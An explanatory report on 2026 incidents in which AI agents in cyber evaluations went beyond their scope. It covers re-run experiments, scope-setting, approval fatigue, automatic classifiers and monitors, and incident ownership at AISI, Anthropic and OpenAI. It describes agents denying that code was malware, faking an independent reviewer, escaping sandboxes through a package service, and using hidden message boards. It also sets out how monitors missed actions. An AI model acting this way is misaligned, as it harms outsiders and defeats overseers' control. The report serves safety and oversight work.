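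When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and planned the timing so that the review would not look coordinated. A maintainer refused the change. Someone else ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

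Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. AISI had isolated the runs from its other systems, but open internet access let the agents influence each other through a public website.

Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that AISI's prompt listed the networks in and out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the public internet, and that nothing enforced the list. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* also reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

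Some prompts also contained an error that marked the intended way into the network as out of scope, which left any agent that believed it with no legitimate way to solve the challenge. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but it does not think the error fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs agents did the same with correct instructions.

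### Re-running the transcripts with different evidence

Anthropic tested what might have stopped its models by cutting the transcripts shortly before harmful actions, editing the evidence, and having the models continue many times. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool results, so no command reached a real system.

| Model | Evidence added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
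| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company's system in about 69% of continuations |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No significant change |
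| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further evidence made little difference. But in re-runs without added evidence, it questioned its authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked directly, it answered 75% of the time that it was authorised. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. For a model like this, a clear scope in the original prompt might well have prevented the attack.

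Mythos 5 is more worrying. At the point where it committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence led it to say that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, about as often as without that evidence.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems when shown it out of context. Separate copies of the model, shown the tool results one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

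The false description in the prompt explains some of this, but probably not all. Suppose the prompt led an agent to believe there was a 1% chance that it was on the real internet. A result 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation would raise that probability to about 17%. A second independent result of the same strength would raise it to about 80%, and a third to about 99%. Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs of a real system, although many were not independent. An agent that weighed evidence this way would have changed its mind early in the run.

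Anthropic also tested how long an instruction remains effective by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came last in Mythos 5's prompt, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% after one more turn of the model's own work and to 40% after three. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A scope statement at the start of a run may therefore have little influence hundreds of turns later.

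Giving the internal research model the option to stop was more effective before it had begun to pursue another plan. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every continuation from the point where it lost its target. In continuations from the later point where it had reasoned about whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns only 40% of the time.

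*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on AISI's incident. The experiments focused on compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work so that a long run can continue without overfilling the prompt. In the original incident, the model's summary described real people as "personas", so the mistake carried over into the next stage of the run. The researchers removed this wording and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

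With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 simulated runs. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore had a much larger effect than the clarifications, but it was not fully reliable. The team notes that developers would normally put a prohibition in the system or user prompt. The model might have followed it more reliably there.

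Mythos 5 also acted against its own correct answers about its situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although its size depended on how the question was worded. An agent's correct explanation of its scope is therefore weak evidence that it will stay within that scope.

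### How often other models do the same

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These figures do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because a second model ran each exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible in this way. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so some of their actions may reflect an unconvincing simulation. Anthropic still finds it concerning that a model would consider aggressive actions acceptable because it believes the environment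 is simulated, since models may not be able to tell reliably whether an environment is real.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were among those four, but both had rates above 30% in Anthropic's exercises. The results differ partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions. A rate from one such test is more useful for comparing models within that test than for estimating the risk of a particular deployment.

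Models' suspicions could also bias these results in either direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better with real ones. Recent Anthropic models suspected that they were in an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real.

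GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they did not go through with an attack. The other models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's lack of attempts is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model with the same attitude might overcome the obstacles.

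The problem also arises outside cyberattack exercises. Anthropic tested models on ordinary software, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. The firm's coding agent does this kind of work and will sometimes receive a ticket that it cannot resolve within its limits.

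### Writing a scope for the coding agent

The firm should first list what the task covers, such as one repository, one service and the package mirror, and state that everything else is out of scope. The prompt should also say that being able to reach a system does not make it part of the task, because Opus 4.7 inferred permission from such access. The harness could generate the prompt's scope text and the sandbox's network rules from the same list. Otherwise, somebody may update one and forget the other.

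The harness should repeat the scope during the run, especially before a release and after each compaction. It should copy the original text rather than rely on the model's summary. This takes up some space in the prompt, but the fading effect Anthropic measured suggests that a single statement at the start is not enough. Somebody should also check before the run that the task is possible within the scope, since AISI's mislabelled entry point shows that an overly strict scope can cause trouble too.

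The agent also needs a command for giving up, and the firm should test that it works. The agent may then abandon some tickets it could have resolved. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it trained Mythos 5. It left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake and no longer believes the exercises were particularly responsible for the laziness. For the firm, an unresolved ticket in the morning is usually less of a problem than an agent that spends the night looking for another way to resolve it.

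### Realism against containment

The coding agent's owners want it to stay within its limits, but people who test for dangerous abilities want to know what a model can do without such limits. If they underestimate a model's abilities, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a test, because real attackers use the internet and scenarios without it are less realistic. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI behaviour, calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running.

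AISI's later work is another argument for realism. Its follow-up experiments were safe because everything in them was simulated, but the simulation made the results harder to interpret. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model so often suspected it was in a simulation. If models increasingly recognise artificial environments, safe tests may reveal less about how they behave in real ones.

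Critics reply that testers cannot rely on a model's restraint when they do not yet know how restrained it is. Willison was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the cyber classifiers were also off. The GitHub maintainers had not agreed to take part in an experiment, so the testers were accepting a risk on other people's behalf. *AI agents went rogue again* also quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says "You just don't test without monitoring" and considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in the summer's incidents.

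The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in the same article that describing agents as "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) makes the related design argument that testers should treat the evaluation environment as part of the threat, not as neutral equipment.

The critics have the stronger case on containment, and AISI has largely accepted it. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, and that evaluators must justify internet access for each test. Realistic tests are still possible, because an agent can have much of what a human attacker uses without being able to affect people outside the test. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but the harm AISI feared came from agents creating accounts, posting messages and sending files.

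| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Load the tools in advance | Realistic attacks on the simulated network | The agent cannot fetch a tool that nobody expected it to need |
| Allow downloads from a short list of sites | Current tools and documentation | An approved site may offer a transitive path or accept uploads |
| Simulate public services such as GitHub | Evidence of whether the agent would attack outsiders | Building them takes work, and the model may suspect that they are fake |
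| Open internet with a live monitor that can block actions | The closest match to a real attacker's conditions | The monitor may miss an action or respond too late |

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring. For most tests, loading the tools in advance or allowing a few download sites is probably enough. Testers could reserve open internet access for cases where the result might change a decision about releasing the model. Even then, they could run each challenge with restricted access first, and may not need the open run if the model solves it.

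Testers can also reduce the chance that an agent mistakes a real organisation for its target. Because somebody may register a matching domain after a test is built, Irregular plans to keep rechecking the names in its scenarios. A simpler precaution would be to use domains ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, although a model might infer from the ending that the target is fake.

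## Approval and monitoring: checking actions before and while they run

A clear scope makes an agent less likely to cause harm, but Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even an explicit prohibition, and an agent can do damage within its scope. Organisations therefore also use approval steps and monitors to check individual actions.

These checks differ mainly in their timing. An approval step can prevent an action because the reviewer sees the request before it runs. A monitor that reads calls after they run can prevent only later ones, which is often still useful. The worst run in AISI's incident lasted more than 34 hours, so an alert in the first few hours could have prevented much of it. But the PocketOS deletion took 9 seconds, which left little time to act on an alert. Some live monitors can block a call before it runs, which makes them approval steps in practice.

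An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense. Only a check before execution can stop an irreversible action. Whether an action is reversible depends on the environment as much as on the command. Deleting a file is reversible if version control holds a copy. Deleting PocketOS's database would have been easy to reverse if the backups had been stored elsewhere. The firm can roll back a bad release from its coding agent within minutes, but it cannot take back a sent email, or customer data that the release exposed.

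Developers can also make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a transactional harness that, if the reviewer blocks a command, undoes it and gives the agent the reason. Undoing works for changes inside the agent's environment, but not for anything that has already left it.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The rate had reached 97% by August 2026. Most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do object when a request seems worth reading.

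In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own systems, so developers with something to lose may be more careful. But this doesn't explain the decline, since the testers had as little to lose at the start of a session as at the end. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic checks, but independent research has produced similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 48% said they read permission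 requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. More encouragingly, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

Many people eventually turn approval requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request contained too little information for a sensible decision, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

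Even an attentive reviewer may lack the facts needed to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain them. An engineer reviewing a request to delete a test database cannot tell from the command whether another team is using the database.

People do better with fewer and clearer requests, although the evidence is indirect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task. But these actions were milder than the commands in Anthropic's experiment. One was buying a $25 airport lounge pass, which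 some participants may have wanted.

Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by setting rules in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the user may be more inclined to approve.

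A better way to reduce permission requests is to confine the agent to a sandbox in which it can act without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. At that rate, 200 requests would fall to 32.

### Automatic approval modes

A second model, rather than a person, can review requests. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. It works roughly as follows.

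1. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check.
2. A classifier examines most other calls. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results its tools return. A fast first stage answers only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags a call, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.
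4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In an unattended run, it stops.

Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions.

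Adding the second stage blocks fewer harmless calls but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. The share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, though the 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

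OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user in reviewing Codex's requests to cross its sandbox boundary. OpenAI stresses that auto-review changes only who reviews a request and grants no new permissions. Auto-review does not check routine actions that the sandbox already allows.

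Independent tests have found much higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about which jobs or files the agent could touch. The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions.

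The checkers missed out-of-scope actions mainly because they lacked information. In 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. When Yang and colleagues added a short scope statement to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer authorised actions.

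A stronger checking model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, replacing the checker with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

The results for Claude Code's auto mode show how much a miss rate depends on the test.

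| Actions tested | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment | 11% |
| Real cases of agents exceeding their users' wishes | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Out-of-scope actions on vague tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 42–67% in three rounds |
| The same actions with the scope stated | 8% |

The tests used different versions of the product, and the last two rows cover only 24 actions. Yang and colleagues also took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so a firm's own statements would probably be less complete. Even so, stating the scope made a large difference, and it also helped the agents themselves. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These were ordinary tasks that the agents could complete within their limits, unlike the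 exercises in which Mythos 5 behaved worst.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The case for automatic review is strongest for obviously dangerous commands, which tired people are bad at reviewing. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

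### A worked example: 200 requests a day

Suppose the firm's coding agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 2,000 is dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones are irreversible. Over 1,000 days, it makes 200,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous and 50 of those are irreversible.

The firm also needs to know the total number of irreversible requests. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* put the share of irreversible actions at 0.8%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). At that rate, the agent would make 1,600 irreversible requests in 1,000 days, or fewer than two a day.

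The rates from Anthropic's experiment suggest that an engineer who reviews all 200 requests each day would reject 8% of the dangerous ones. This assumes the engineer rejects 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% among the other 150, so the average is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%.

| Arrangement | Requests to a person per day | Irreversible dangerous actions that run (of 50) | Reversible dangerous actions that run (of 50) |
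|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything and rejects 8% of dangerous requests | 200 | 46 | 46 |
| A person reviews only irreversible actions and still rejects 8% | 1.6 | 46 | 50 |
| The same, but the person rejects 17% | 1.6 | 41.5 | 50 |
| The same, but the person rejects 60% | 1.6 | 20 | 50 |
| A classifier that misses 17% checks everything, and a person who rejects 60% also reviews irreversible actions | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.5 |

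Sending only irreversible actions to the engineer removes 198,400 decisions over 1,000 days and, even if the engineer becomes no more alert, lets through four more dangerous actions, all of them reversible. The engineer would probably become more alert, because one in 32 of the remaining requests would be dangerous instead of one in 2,000. Yan found a rejection rate of about 60% with a short list of plainly described actions, but nobody has shown that engineers reviewing production changes would match it.

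The advantage depends on labelling actions correctly. If the harness wrongly treats a fifth of the irreversible dangerous requests as reversible, ten of them will never reach the engineer. PocketOS could easily have made this mistake, since a deletion looks reversible to anyone who believes the backups are separate. Reversible actions can also do lasting damage if nobody notices them in time, so the firm still needs a monitor and backups it has practised restoring.

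The last row assumes that the classifier and the engineer make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to miss the same requests, perhaps because the requests break an unstated rule, as many as 8.5 irreversible dangerous actions could run instead of 3.4. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block about 800 harmless requests while catching 83 dangerous ones. These false alarms are tolerable if the agent can usually find another legitimate way to finish its work, but they would be a nuisance if every block woke an engineer.

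### Replaying the 2026 incidents

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their monitors and automatic reviewers on records of the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it tested.

Anthropic tested several systems on its first three incidents. One of them, auto mode, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It thinks the third run may have looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. In a few re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again.

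An offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the actions have run, did worst on the most serious case, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It missed the rest because it treated as true the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Removing the reasoning from every monitor's input would not solve the problem. The same monitor flagged the internal research model only because that model had described the harm it was causing in its reasoning; its tool calls and their results did not trigger an alert. It therefore seems sensible to run two monitors, one with access to the agent's reasoning and one without, and to investigate when either raises an alert.

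Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is good evidence that they would catch a close repeat, but tests of this kind tend to make monitors look better than they are.

One reason is that the developers already know what to look for. Anthropic built its live monitors after the incidents, partly in response to them. OpenAI acknowledges that it improved its retrospective reviews "with the benefit of hindsight". The next incident may involve behaviour that nobody has thought to include in a monitor's instructions.

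Testing only on incidents also doesn't measure false alarms. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, flagged all three incidents from the instructions alone, probably because the instructions described a cyberattack exercise. They would presumably have stopped a harmless run of the same exercise too.

Three incidents are also too few to rule out that the monitor misses most incidents. A monitor that catches only 37% of incidents has about a 5% chance of catching all three, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

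A replay shows whether a monitor would have raised an alert, but not how people would have responded. On 27 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of its security tools raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop.

A fairer test uses attacks that the monitor's developers have never seen. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved auto mode, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set. On that set, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were synthetic,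 this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, but the improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes did more than fix the specific failures Apollo had shared.

### What a usable monitor needs

A monitor first needs a statement of the agent's scope. The firm could give it the same list of permitted systems used for the agent's prompt and network rules. The monitor also needs information about what each action affects, because a command to cancel a job may contain only a number and not show who owns the job. Yang and colleagues tested nine models under a common procedure and found that stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and that adding tool results reduced them further to 2%. Without a stated scope, the tool results did not help overall.

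This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for hiding tool results from its classifier. As a possible compromise, ordinary software could look up the target's owner and environment and pass only those facts to the monitor, so the monitor never reads text a stranger wrote.

The monitor's rules should also forbid it from approving an out-of-scope action just because the risk seems low. In one round of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

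The monitor also has to cover every run. Before its incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Its first search found attacks at such a low rate that a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, but the Hugging Face attack came from research workloads.

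A monitor can also miss actions within a run. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier independent test of auto mode, attributed many of auto mode's misses to file edits that the classifier never checked. Skipping edits inside the project folder is reasonable when a developer will review them, but less so when the folder contains settings that control a live service. The firm should list the actions its monitor does not check and decide which other control covers each one.

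A monitor must also be able to halt a run. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations blocks the flagged call, ends the task and alerts a person. That suits a test in which the model's usual safeguards are off, but it would be too drastic for every doubtful action by the firm's coding agent. With 200 checked calls a night and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If every alarm ended the run, the agent would fail to finish its work on more than half of nights. The firm could end the run only for serious violations, such as an attempt to reach a system outside the sandbox, and block other flagged calls without ending the run.

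Somebody must then respond to the alerts. Staff at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, an easy mistake when most warnings are false. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. An alert at the firm should include the affected system, the scope rule the action would break, and whether the action is reversible. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend making reversibility clearer in permission requests. If nobody answers, the harness should keep the action on hold, because a repair can usually wait until morning.

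## Ownership: who decides, who is told and who can stop a run

Holding an action until morning works only if someone is then responsible for reviewing it and has the authority to refuse it. Written policies often assign neither. OpenAI refers to strengthening its "existing" AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so its staff probably had a written plan when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had still let a suspicious evaluation continue in June, and in July they restarted such evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system.

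A control owner is the named person or team accountable for whether a safeguard works, with the authority to act when it doesn't. A decision right is the authority to make a particular choice, such as stopping a run, without asking anyone else. Escalation means passing a concern, within a set time, to someone who holds the relevant decision right. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to run with a known weakness until a set date. The firm with the coding agent could have a sensible policy on each of these and still have none of them in place.

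| Arrangement | What a written policy might require | What the firm also has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control owner | Keep the package mirror patched | The head of the platform team answers for the mirror and may take it offline |
| Decision right | Stop dangerous runs | The engineer on call may stop any run without asking |
| Escalation | Report unusual behaviour | Anyone who sees the agent try to leave its sandbox tells the security lead within 30 minutes |
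| Risk acceptance | Keep agents off the internet | The head of platform accepts that the mirror can contact public registries, until 1 March or the next change of model |

The policies in the middle column are addressed to everyone, so each employee can reasonably assume that a colleague is handling the matter. They also include no guidance for when two policies conflict, for example when stopping a dangerous run would delay a release.

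The owner of a control and the person who can stop a run will often be different people. The head of platform may be asleep when the agent starts misusing the mirror, so the engineer on call needs the authority to stop the agent, even without owning any of the systems it touches. Many people should be able to stop a run, but fewer should be able to restart one, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only a few hours, whereas a mistaken restart can repeat the incident.

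A risk acceptance should lapse when the model changes, even if its expiry date is months away. The danger from a weakness in the mirror depends on how good the agent is at finding it, and the firm might switch to a more capable model a week after signing.

### Early signs at OpenAI, May and June 2026

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing the Hugging Face incident as the work of rogue agents. They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

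The public evidence about those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies.

OpenAI trained and tested its models in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which did the same job as the firm's mirror. OpenAI ran the service itself, using a JFrog product, and gave many workloads the same credential to access it. The service could reach the internet, so it was a potential transitive path from the sandboxes to the internet. OpenAI says it balanced security and usefulness according to its "understanding of the threat at the time".

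On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it referred to files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to leave their own. Agents that OpenAI intended to keep separate were now using the service as a message board. They did not need to exploit a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential let them write to the service. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

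Around that time, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, if anyone. The team had no rule requiring it to report such behaviour and no designated person to report it to. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have".

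Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used publicly exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. If someone had investigated the May incident at the time, OpenAI would have learnt that its agents would use strangers' credentials, and it could have warned Hugging Face.

On 26 June, agents in a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and established that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

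ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack software, so an attack coming from ExploitGym may have looked like the test working. But the responders had identified the source of the activity without establishing that it was allowed. They needed a rule to stop any run, whatever its purpose, that attacks anything except its assigned target. OpenAI says that the staff "advised", but has not said who had the authority to decide otherwise. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

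Some employees had apparently raised concerns with people who did have that authority. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from September. According to the Times, two employees emailed executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no additional security measures followed.

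If this is right, escalation worked but the resulting decision was poor, so better reporting rules would not have helped. A formal risk acceptance might have helped, because it would have required an executive to sign a statement that the tests would run without adequate monitoring, give a reason, and set a date to reconsider.

### The repair and the restart, 4 to 8 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised user account and other changes that indicated an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and without the shared credential. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

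This was quick and thorough as a response to a software flaw. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although the staff who handled the 27 June alert had identified it eight days earlier. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect, and nobody had examined why it existed.

Cleaning the server also could not change what the models had learnt. During the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available, OpenAI had trained the research model that later led the attack. According to its technical report, training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in unintended ways, which reinforced the habit. A specialist in model behaviour might have expected agents with that history to look for another way out.

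OpenAI's timeline also records three failed attempts on 6 July, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Anyone who checked the service's logs before approving the restart could have seen that the attempts had not stopped.

OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or on what conditions. It lacked a person who both knew the whole history and had the right to refuse the restart. Such a person could have required an explanation of the agents' behaviour, as well as a repair of the flaw they had used, before allowing it.

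Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website. The restart had lasted a day at most. That afternoon, the agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a flag. ExploitGym had cautioned that some tasks might be impossible, because not every weakness can be exploited. In its investigation, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models.

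The 198 tasks in the unsolved group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and the other 700 made up 7%. A task from the unsolved group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

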